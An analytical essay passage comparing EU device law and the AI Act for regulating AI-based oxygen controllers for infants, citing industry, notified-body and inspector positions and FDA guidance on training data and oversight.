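MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* makes the industry's case for relying on device law. It argues that the risk to a patient is inseparable from the device, so a separate assessment of the AI would repeat work without making anyone safer. Oxygen control partly supports this argument. Masking, false readings and over-reliance can occur even with a simple formula, and FDA's guidance addresses all three whether or not the software is AI. The AI Act, by contrast, could require oversight of a trained controller but not of a fixed-rule controller that poses the same danger to the infant.

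Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from the association of notified bodies, explains that the EU plans a single integrated assessment under both laws, which weakens the complaint about duplication. But Team-NB warns that notified bodies may need a new designation before they can carry out this assessment, which could cause delays.

General device rules may also leave gaps. In its guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the training process and show that the data represent the intended patients, but it leaves specific recommendations on machine learning to discussions with each manufacturer. The AI Act sets legal requirements for training data and gives the hospital its own oversight duty. Both would be useful for a controller trained on patient records, because the choice of infants and sensors in those records could determine how it treats the next infant.

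The quality of independent assessment matters under either law. Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, TÜV-Verband, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position on the device-law revision could create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, while MedTech Europe's members have an interest in fewer of them. The inspectors have the better argument for this class of device, in which a frozen reading once caused the oxygen to be raised to its limit.

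Device law is probably adequate for today's controllers, if regulators require evidence that nurses can catch the failures they are expected to catch. A trained controller also needs a locked version, limits enforced by separate software, and a supervised trial on infants before anyone relies on results from records. Regulators could require all of this under device law, but the AI Act makes it harder for them to overlook the training data and the hospital's part in oversight.
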